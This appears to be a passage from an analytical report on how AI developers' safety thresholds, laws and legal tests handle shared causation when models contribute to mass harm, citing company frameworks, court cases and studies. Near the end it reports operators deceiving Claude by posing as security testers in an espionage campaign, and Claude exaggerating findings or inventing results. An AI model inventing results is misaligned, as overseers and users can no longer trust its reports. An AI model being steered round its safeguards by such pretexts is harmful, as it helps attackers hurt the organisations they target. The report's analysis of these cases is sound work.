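- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues doubt all three, especially the last, because models with different strengths can do more harm when used together. Suppose ten attackers would try a famous model first, and only six would find an obscure rival and manage to run it. If the famous model refuses, the other four get no help from either model, so the refusal isn't pointless even though the rival exists.

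A company also has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Developers find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them.

Even if the models are interchangeable, each developer can make the same excuse. A comment published with *marginal risk is bs* gives a deliberately oversimplified example about AI that escapes human control. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. Each of the three could say that stopping its work would lower the risk by less than 3 percentage points. Those three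 reductions add up to less than 9 points, but stopping all three developers would remove the whole 89.28%.

Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one mine had protected its workers, exposure at the other four would still have caused the cancer. At least four of the five would have had to protect their workers to prevent it. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

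The philosopher Derek Parfit defended the moral idea behind such rulings in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, since the other's bullet would have been fatal anyway. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant acts are those of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example with three models, that group would include all three developers.

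Applying Parfit's argument to AI is an interpretation, and the parallel is imperfect because both people in his example fired at the victim, whereas two of the three models contributed nothing to the attack. The argument therefore better supports criticising the three releases as a group than calling an unused model a cause of this harm. It also doesn't follow that one developer would achieve anything by holding back alone. If the others were certain to release their models anyway, holding back would deprive legitimate users of its model without saving anyone.

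### Which comparison for which decision?

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what would change if it withheld it. The right baseline is whatever people would otherwise have over a stated period, including competitors' models with their actual safeguards. In the first table, that gives a difference of 1 percentage point. An open-weight release needs a longer period because published weights stay available, while a competitor can later restrict a model it runs on its own computers. If a company justified an open release by pointing to a competitor's closed model, the competitor could restrict that model a year later and leave the company's own as the only dangerous one available.

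The company should publish the total risk as well, since a small addition may be unacceptable when the total is already high. Anthropic's regular risk reports are meant to be candid about total risk even where a model adds little to it, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy.

A company's safety policy applies to many releases, so comparing each model with the last is unsuitable. A comparison with a fixed date, or with an estimate of what would happen without any of the company's models, can reveal the accumulated effect. The policy may also influence competitors. If every company is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's, one careless developer can set the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards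 because another airline had killed more people. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

A regulator can set rules for all developers at once, so its baseline should exclude competitors' models if the rules would cover them too. The same applies to voluntary standards that every developer adopts, such as those OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026. In the first table, the regulator would compare the 11% success rate with the 5% that people achieve using the internet alone. The difference is 6 percentage points, six times the difference the company would find when considering its own release.

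The regulator may be unable to prevent all of that increase. If the older models' weights are already public, people will keep using them whatever the new rules require, so the rules can't bring the success rate below 8%. They could prevent at most 3 of the 6 points. Preventing the other 3 would have required rules before the older models came out.

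## Which causal test do developers' thresholds and laws apply?

A company's safety policy turns one of these comparisons into a rule. The policy sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Many thresholds for mass harm depend on a causal verb such as "enable", "assist" or "contribute", and these verbs set different tests:

- **Necessity:** nobody could bring about the harm without this model.
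- **Difference-making:** people succeed more often, or do more damage, with the model than with some baseline.
- **Contribution:** the model plays a large enough part in the harm, even if something else could have played it.

This classification is an interpretation. In epidemiological terms, a necessity test checks for a necessary cause, and a difference-making test counts excess cases. A contribution test also counts harms that the model only made happen sooner, if it contributed enough to them. Some thresholds have no causal test and depend only on what a model can do.

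### Meta's change of verb

Meta (2025) based its *Frontier AI Framework* on necessity. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of a set of "threat scenarios", each describing how someone's use of a model could lead to a catastrophe. In the 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta mainly asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

| Level | 2025 version | 2026 version |
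|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards can't remove the risk. Meta stops development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't remove the risk. Meta continues only if it can bring the risk down. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable it. Meta doesn't release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta releases the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
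| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. | The model could not substantially contribute. |

A model can fail to "uniquely enable" a scenario because it is too weak, or because a rival model or a hired expert could enable it too. Meta reasoned as if only the first were possible. It argued that each scenario was an essential part of the route to the catastrophe, so if a model did not uniquely enable that part, the part was "still a barrier" and nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. That follows if the model is too weak, but not if the model and its rivals are all strong enough for an attacker to get past the barrier with any of them.

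Other barriers to a catastrophe could also keep a model out of the top level. If a model seemed to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for such barriers. If it found any, it would write new scenarios about them and assess the model again. A model that supplied one necessary component could then be kept out of the "critical" level, but only while another component stayed out of reach.

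The line between "high" and "critical" was also hard to draw. A "high" model significantly improved performance on tasks needed for a catastrophe but did not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Yet if a person lacks only what the model supplies, a significant improvement at that task enables the scenario. The same model could be "critical" for that person and "high" for someone who also lacks other things the scenario requires. The distinction mattered mostly for whether development continued, since Meta would not release a model at either level without reducing the risk to moderate. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that evaluators had no definitive numerical measure of uplift, and left the final assessment to senior staff.

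The new verb changes less than it appears to, because the old "high" level already covered a model that gave attackers a lot of help without being the only source of it. Meta has also kept "uniquely enable" as one way for a model to reach "critical", and it no longer promises to stop development outright at that level.

The scenarios have changed more. In one cybersecurity scenario from 2025, the model had to fully automate an attack on a company network with state-of-the-art protection. In the new version, the model need only contribute substantially to compromising a network with security typical of its kind, and the attack must take much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. A model that did half the work of breaking into an ordinary company's network would not have met the 2025 description but could meet the new one.

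Meta also revised its rule for which catastrophes its policy considers. Both versions cover only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people can't bring about at that scale or cost with existing tools. In the 2025 version, existing tools could include other companies' models, so an outcome could have dropped out of the policy once rival models made it possible. The 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from existing tools. OpenAI had made nearly the same change in April 2025, when it adapted Meta's original criteria for its own policy.

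Meta's definitions of the levels don't quantify "substantially". In cybersecurity, its testers start with simple hacking puzzles. If the model has less than a 75% chance of solving them within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and then runs more realistic tests. Meta's example of a result that would confirm the rating is completing at least one simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

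These tests measure what the model can do alone, and its contribution to harm is inferred from the score. One of the harder tests comes closer to testing for a component cause, because it measures whether the model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers.

### "Counterfactual" help at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the clearest difference-making test. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The word "meaningful" doesn't specify how large the difference must be. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so most people don't count as novices.

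The word appears in only some of the thresholds. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can "enable" an expert to develop a dangerous new type of threat, and OpenAI gives no baseline. A model also reaches that level if, connected to suitable equipment, it can complete the whole process without human intervention. That is a test of capability, and a model would pass it even if ten others could do the same. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. A bottleneck can be read as a scarce component cause, but it no longer exists once a rival has removed it, so the threshold implicitly depends on a baseline that changes over time.

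Neither biological level covers help for experts making a *known* weapon, since "High" concerns novices and "Critical" concerns new threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in its lowest tier for these weapons a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". If "minor" applies only to "uplift", a model could greatly lower barriers to experts and remain in the lowest tier.

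### Anthropic's requirement that a model replace an expert

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to the independent summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's "High" but has no dated baseline. Anthropic still seems to make a comparison in practice. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model gave only limited uplift to people "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons.

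Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in 2026. ConductAtlas, an organisation that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold used to concern assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

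The two descriptions set different causal tests. A model can assist a team by saving it time, checking its work or filling a gap in its knowledge. To substitute for a specialist, it has to supply all the expertise that the team would otherwise need a rare specialist to provide. Anthropic focuses on substitution because it considers rare expertise the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, a model that replaces the specialist would supply the last necessary cause for many more groups, while a model that speeds up a specialist's work would mostly help groups that already have one. However, lack of time might also stop a group with one overworked specialist, and the revised wording gives that little weight.

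In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind instead asked whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is a difference-making test because it counts only additional harm. Expected harm depends on both the probability of harm and its size, which is what the additive scale measures. Of the companies' wordings, this one is closest to the quantity a risk modeller would calculate, and it is also the hardest to test directly.

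### What the laws ask

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". As enacted, it defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's own policy defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses California's lower figures in the separate document it wrote to comply with the law.

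"Materially contribute" is a contribution test. The act doesn't define "materially", but it limits how a model can contribute. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model has to provide expert-level assistance, so a person can do the rest. For cyberattacks, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A model that helped a human hacker with half of the work would fall outside the cyber part of the definition, even if the help was indispensable. The definition also covers a model that, without such oversight, does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

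Two exclusions bear on shared causation. One covers information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use the exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. In effect, the law sets a baseline without modern AI, as OpenAI's 2021 date does, but the law's baseline changes as new textbooks and websites appear.

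The other exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to add only reassurance, though it does confirm that harm can still count when other software is involved.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered harms that a developer's use, storage or release of a model had "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to include death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. If another person inflicted it, the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The person's actions also had to be a foreseeable result of that conduct, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means.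 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The June wording therefore illustrates a stricter test but is not a guide to developers' current duties.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, describes the risk from weapons as one of "enabling" attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Both are comparisons, which makes this a difference-making test. The description doesn't include a baseline, so the developer has to choose one and defend it. OpenAI uses the same description in its compliance document, then applies its own 2021 baseline to one of the tiers.

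### One case under every test

In an invented case, a skilled group is working towards a known type of harm that requires six steps. One step would take the group eight months without AI, and a new model cuts this to two. A rival model, already on sale, could have saved the same six months. The group could complete the other steps anyway. The harm is of a size and type that every document covers, and this is the most dangerous help anyone gets from the new model.

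| Wording | Does the model meet it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Meta 2025, "uniquely enable" | No | The rival could have helped, and the group could have managed alone |
| Meta 2025, "significant uplift" | Probably | The model greatly speeds up a necessary task |
| Meta 2026, "substantially contribute" | Probably | Saving time can count, and the rival is no excuse |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology and chemistry | No | The users are not novices |
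| Anthropic, CB-1 | No | The users have more than a basic technical background |
| Anthropic, CB-2 as revised | No | The weapon is not novel, and the model doesn't replace an expert |
| California, "materially contribute" | Probably, if the help is at expert level | A rival model is not an excuse, but a public textbook could be |
| New York's 2025 bill, "materially enabled" | Unclear | The group would have succeeded later anyway |
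| EU Code, "significantly lowering the barriers" | Unclear | It depends on the baseline and on whether six months is a barrier |

These verdicts are interpretations of short phrases, and a company's lawyers might well reach different ones. The "no" answers have three separate explanations, which calling the model "below the threshold" would hide. The model doesn't meet "uniquely enable" because someone or something else could have done the same thing. It doesn't meet OpenAI's "High" or Anthropic's CB-1 because of who the users are, and it doesn't meet CB-2 because of the type of weapon and the kind of help.

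Changing one fact at a time shows how much each matters. If the rival model did not exist, Meta's 2025 test for "critical" would still give "no", because the group could manage without any model. If the group were novices who could not have completed the step with 2021 tools, OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1 would probably change to "yes", with or without the rival. "Uniquely enable" would still give "no" while the rival was on sale. If the weapon were new, CB-2 would still give "no", because the model saved the group six months but did not replace a specialist. Anthropic's earlier description, which covered assistance to expert-backed teams, might have given "yes".

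Meta's 2026 scenarios explicitly include some gains in speed. In one, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a new biological threat. This comes close to counting cases where the harm would have happened later without the model.

### How developers applied the tests in 2026

However a threshold is worded, the developer still has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further steps, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest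 models OpenAI intended to release. That pause was also a response to a separate security incident.

By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the model's system card, repeated this judgement two days later, when the company released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards.

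This was a judgement about capability. OpenAI did not have to show that attackers would do worse with another model, because its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity includes no such comparison. In component-cause terms, "with the right tools and access" describes part of the causal complement, which the threshold assumes somebody has. This makes the threshold easier to apply and more cautious than one about counterfactual help, but the label doesn't indicate how many attacks the model would add.

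OpenAI had earlier resolved doubt the same way under a test that does require a comparison. It treated *ChatGPT agent*, a system that carries out tasks online, as "High" in biology while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

On CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If the threshold were about assistance, that would come close to admitting that the model had crossed it. The two judgments are consistent under the revised wording, because a model can greatly help an expert team without being able to replace an expert.

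In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". It judged that the model met CB-1 but could not functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic based most of this judgement on tests in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. In these tests, the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or guidance with well-calibrated confidence. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

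Those failures are more relevant to whether a model can replace a specialist than to whether it can help one. Judgement and original ideas are much of what a specialist brings, but a specialist who already has good judgement may only need a fast assistant. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the revised threshold than to the old one.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, either. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic had nevertheless introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although it thought the model had crossed only one. The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. The case of the skilled group that saved six months would probably reach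 a warning level, even though it crosses neither of Anthropic's present thresholds. It would be difficult to decide which bottlenecks matter, since removing one does little for a group that is stuck at another.

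## How can a model's part be judged after a harm has occurred?

Thresholds like these depend on forecasts of what a model's users will do as a group. After a harm, investigators have to explain a single event, and a forecast may be a poor guide to it. A model that barely changes the number of successful attacks could still have given one attacker the only thing they still lacked. An attacker could also have ignored the model's answers, in which case the model played no part in that attack even if it tripled the number of successful attacks overall.

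Group statistics rarely settle a single case, as Ann's headache and the rule that the risk must double both showed. But investigators may have better evidence about one event than a controlled trial could provide. They may be able to read the attacker's conversations and find out which answers the attacker used and what else the attacker had tried. To draw a conclusion from those facts, they need a test of causation, and lawyers have several.

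### But-for causes and substantial factors

Suppose a burglar wants to empty a warehouse. The burglar has a van but doesn't know the door code. A guard texts the code to the burglar, who empties the warehouse that night.

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The burglary would not have happened without the guard's message, so the message was a cause. The burglar's decision and the van were causes too.

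Now suppose a cleaner texts the burglar the same code at the same moment as the guard, and the burglar reads both messages before setting out. Either message would have been enough without the other, so neither is a but-for cause, even though each contained everything the burglar still needed. Under the but-for test, two AI models that gave an attacker the same answer on the same evening would both count as harmless.

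The but-for test can also fail when only one factor had any effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all other applicants without looking. The bank rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have seen her score and rejected her anyway. The bank would also have rejected her if her score had been good, because it would never have looked at it. Changing either fact alone would not have got her the loan, so the test implies that neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection, even though her gender clearly did.

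American courts adopted the substantial-factor test partly for cases in which two fires merged and destroyed a property that either fire would have destroyed alone. In one such case in 1920, Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed a jury to hold a railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. A jury applying this test could find that both the guard and the cleaner contributed to the burglary.

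The test's weakness is the word "substantial", which combines the question of whether someone contributed at all with whether they contributed enough to matter. A juror might think a text message trivial compared with a night spent loading a van, even if the burglary depended on the message. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, abandoned the test in its 2010 volume on physical harm because it had proved confusing. California still uses it, and the state's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial.

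### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright separated the two questions in a 1985 article, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under Wright's NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

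Without the cleaner's message, the guard's message, the burglar's decision and the van were together sufficient for the burglary. The burglar's decision and the van would not have been sufficient by themselves, so under the test the guard's message was a cause. The same reasoning, with the two messages swapped, shows that the cleaner's message was also a cause.

This is almost the component-cause framework, in which each component is also necessary within its set. The main difference is that epidemiologists use the framework to describe how a disease can arise in a population, while Wright's test applies to one event. Every member of the set must therefore have been present and played its part on that occasion. This matters if the burglar read only the guard's message but would have opened the cleaner's if the guard's had not arrived:

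| What happened | But-for causes among the messages | NESS causes among the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the guard sent the code | The guard's | The guard's |
| Both sent it and the burglar read both | Neither | Both |
| Both sent it and the burglar read only the guard's | Neither | The guard's |

The last row has the same structure as the earlier case, in which an attacker got information from one of three interchangeable models. Each model's attributable fraction was 0%. Under the NESS test, the model the attacker used was a cause and the other two were not, which seems right as an account of what happened.

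However, the test works only if someone already knows much of how the harm came about. To rule out the cleaner in the last row, an investigator has to know that the burglar never read the cleaner's message. Critics consider the test circular because deciding which set of conditions played out in full is close to deciding which one caused the harm. Chat logs can show what an attacker saw but are less likely to show what the attacker relied on. It is also hard to call any set "sufficient" when it includes a human decision, since the burglar could have changed their mind at the door.

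### Grading the contributors

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. For a cause, as Urbaniak and colleagues explain, the degree is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If only the guard sent the code, the burglary depended on the guard's message, so k is 0 and the guard's degree is 1. If the cleaner also sent it and the burglar read both messages, the burglary would depend on the guard's message only if the cleaner's were removed, so k is 1 and each sender's degree is one half. With ten senders, each one's degree would be one tenth.

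The burglar and the van each have a degree of 1 in every version, because the burglary always depended on both. In the version with two senders, the degrees for the burglar, the van and the two messages add up to 3. Shapley values divide a fixed total, but these degrees and separate attributable fractions don't.

Under this formula, each developer's degree of responsibility shrinks as more developers' models give the attacker the same answer, though it never reaches zero. This may be a reasonable measure of how close each answer came to being decisive, but it would be a poor basis for penalties, because developers could reduce their own penalties by all making the same mistake.

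The degree also doesn't depend on how likely the route to the harm was. Urbaniak and colleagues compare someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops it 200 feet away, where it sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail and the squirrel carries the flames to the pumps. A method that only checks whether the match is decisive in *some* set of circumstances gives the same result for both people. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many possible circumstances and can give unusual ones less weight. Their method requires a model of causes and effects detailed enough to simulate what would have happened in each set of circumstances, which would be very hard to build for a human attacker.

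### Audita's record of who commanded what

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) applies graded responsibility to groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands. The system keeps a signed record of every message. After an accident, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the others and checks each reported cause by rerunning the events without that cause. It reports separately whether each participant breached a duty.

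If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, Audita gives each a grade of one half. Du and Chen state that the grades "need not sum to one". They also report that their test identifies the same causes as Wright's when the incident is monotone (roughly, when no contributing factor ever prevents the harm). Every type of incident in their paper is monotone, but misuse of a language model that gives wrong answers may not be.

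Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated incidents based on the structures of 42 public records of robot accidents, and it recovered the correct grades exactly. Those grades came from much the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the result shows that the program applies the definition correctly, but not that the definition is right.

Du and Chen asked language models to judge the incidents. In accidents that were nobody's fault, the models assigned blame to someone every time, even when the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita assigned none. An investigator who asks "who caused this?" should probably not assume there is a culprit.

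Audita was built for records of multi-agent systems, and nobody has shown that it works for mass-harm cases. It requires a complete record of how the participants influenced one another. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita could no longer detect some of the responsibility. In a case of misuse, most of what matters might be outside the record, such as what the attacker bought, read elsewhere or learned from other people. Exact results also require a system that investigators can rerun, which is impossible when the system includes the attacker.

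Du and Chen also found that a malicious participant can make an innocent one a genuine cause of harm, so being a cause is not enough to justify blame. Suppose the burglar decides to break in only if the guard says "good evening". If the guard says it, the greeting is a but-for cause of the burglary. In 600 simulated incidents of this general kind, the innocent participant always received the highest causal grade, 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had breached no duty.

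### When someone else chooses to do the harm

The guard's message led to a burglary only because the burglar chose to use it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain of responsibility. Someone tracing the loss backwards would stop at the burglar and treat the guard's message as background. On this view, the guard may have given the burglar an opportunity without causing the loss.

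This is the best legal form of the objection that "the human did it". Unlike the earlier versions, it doesn't depend on how many steps the human completed or whether the human could have managed alone. But the model is still a component cause. Wright would treat the objection as a limit on who should pay, which is decided after establishing what contributed to the harm.

The usual reply is that people sometimes have a duty to guard against this kind of choice. In an English case from 1948, *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while fetching wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator was liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. American courts often reason similarly. They ask whether the other person's crime was one of the dangers that made the conduct careless, as burglary would be if a guard gave a stranger the code knowing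 why the stranger wanted it.

Foreseeability could count for or against a developer. A company that has published thresholds for misuse would have difficulty claiming that misuse in general was unforeseeable. But knowing that some users will be dangerous is different from knowing what a particular user intends, so the content of that user's conversations with the model matters a great deal, as does whether the company had reviewed them.

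Hart and Honoré's principle also applies only if the act was free and informed. It is therefore strongest for a professional criminal who knows what they want from a model, and weaker for a child or someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged, because their choice may itself be partly a result of the conversation. Many of the lawsuits against developers allege this kind of influence, so they may be a poor guide to how courts would treat a deliberate attack.

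### How people assign causality to AI

Ordinary people's judgments are relevant because Hart and Honoré drew on common sense, as jurors do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers recruited 50 people for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI system and a person both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each caused the outcome, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each.

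| Story | Average causality rating for the person | Average causality rating for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking, and the AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the person to make money by hacking, and the person does it | about 84 | about 56 |

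The first three rows come from the second experiment and the last row from the third. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for the second experiment, but the group sizes they report add up to 162. The differences between the ratings are too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

The first row describes misuse, and participants considered the person more causal even though the AI carried out the crime. On average, they put the likelihood of the harm at 24 out of 100 without the person and 22 without the AI, and the difference was not significant. The but-for test alone therefore does not explain why they rated the person as more causal. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people gave weight to intention and autonomy, and saw the AI as a tool under the person's control.

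Their fourth experiment added the developer. In the misuse version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants still gave the user the highest causality rating, but the developer's was not significantly lower. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's rating and changed the AI's little. The developer's rating was not clearly different in the other version, where the developer had never run the tests.

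The fifth experiment split the AI into two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this change lowered the user's average causality rating from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing and nobody had told participants that the ratings should add up to a fixed total. A lawyer could presumably influence a jury the same way by describing an AI system as several parts.

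All the experiments used the same fictional crime, and in every misuse story where the person gave the orders, the AI did the hacking itself. So they don't show how people would judge a model that only explained one step to someone who then did the rest.

### A share of the work is not a share of causation

People could easily confuse the two in a case like the one Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation.

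The 80–90% figure measures how much of the activity the AI carried out, not what proportion of the break-ins depended on it. In the warehouse example, a friend who loaded nine tenths of the goods would have done far more work than the guard, but the burglar might have loaded everything alone in a few more hours.

The people in the espionage campaign chose the targets and set the AI to work, so their attributable fraction is 100%. Claude's fraction could be far below 80% if the group would otherwise have hired more hackers or used another model, or close to 100% if the group would not have attempted a campaign of that size without Claude. Anthropic's account includes no comparison with what the group would have done without Claude, so it can't be used to determine Claude's fraction.

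Under the NESS test, Claude was a cause of any break-in to which its work contributed a necessary part, regardless of what the group could have done instead. The operators were also causes, and they had deceived the model by claiming to do legitimate security testing. Hart and Honoré thought that a deliberate act of this sort usually shifts responsibility to the person who commits it. Someone who wanted to hold Anthropic responsible would have to argue that the deception was foreseeable and that better safeguards would have stopped it.

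The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results, so some of its activity was useless and people had to check the rest.

### What courts have decided

Searches that were not exhaustive found no court ruling by 5 December 2026 on whether a chatbot was a legal cause of violence against another person. The rulings so far are mostly about whether cases can proceed, which courts should hear them and what evidence the public can see. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary in a law journal, predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in negligence and wrongful death claims, and that these claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

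In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, including the wrongful death claim (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). When deciding whether to dismiss a claim at this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

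In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder-suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the decision concerned a parallel case in state court. Courthouse News reports that the judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The decision was not about causation. The state case is one of 13 that a San Francisco judge had already grouped together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

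At an emergency hearing the same month, another California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). A judge can grant a temporary order like this to prevent possible harm without deciding what caused any earlier harm.

Other cases raise the question of the deliberate human act. A woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response to a separate free speech defence. O'Brien (2026) describes a lawsuit against Google in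 which a father alleges that the chatbot Gemini drew his son into delusions and guided him towards staging a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport before the son killed himself. If the allegation about delusions is true, the son's acts would be harder to describe as free and informed.

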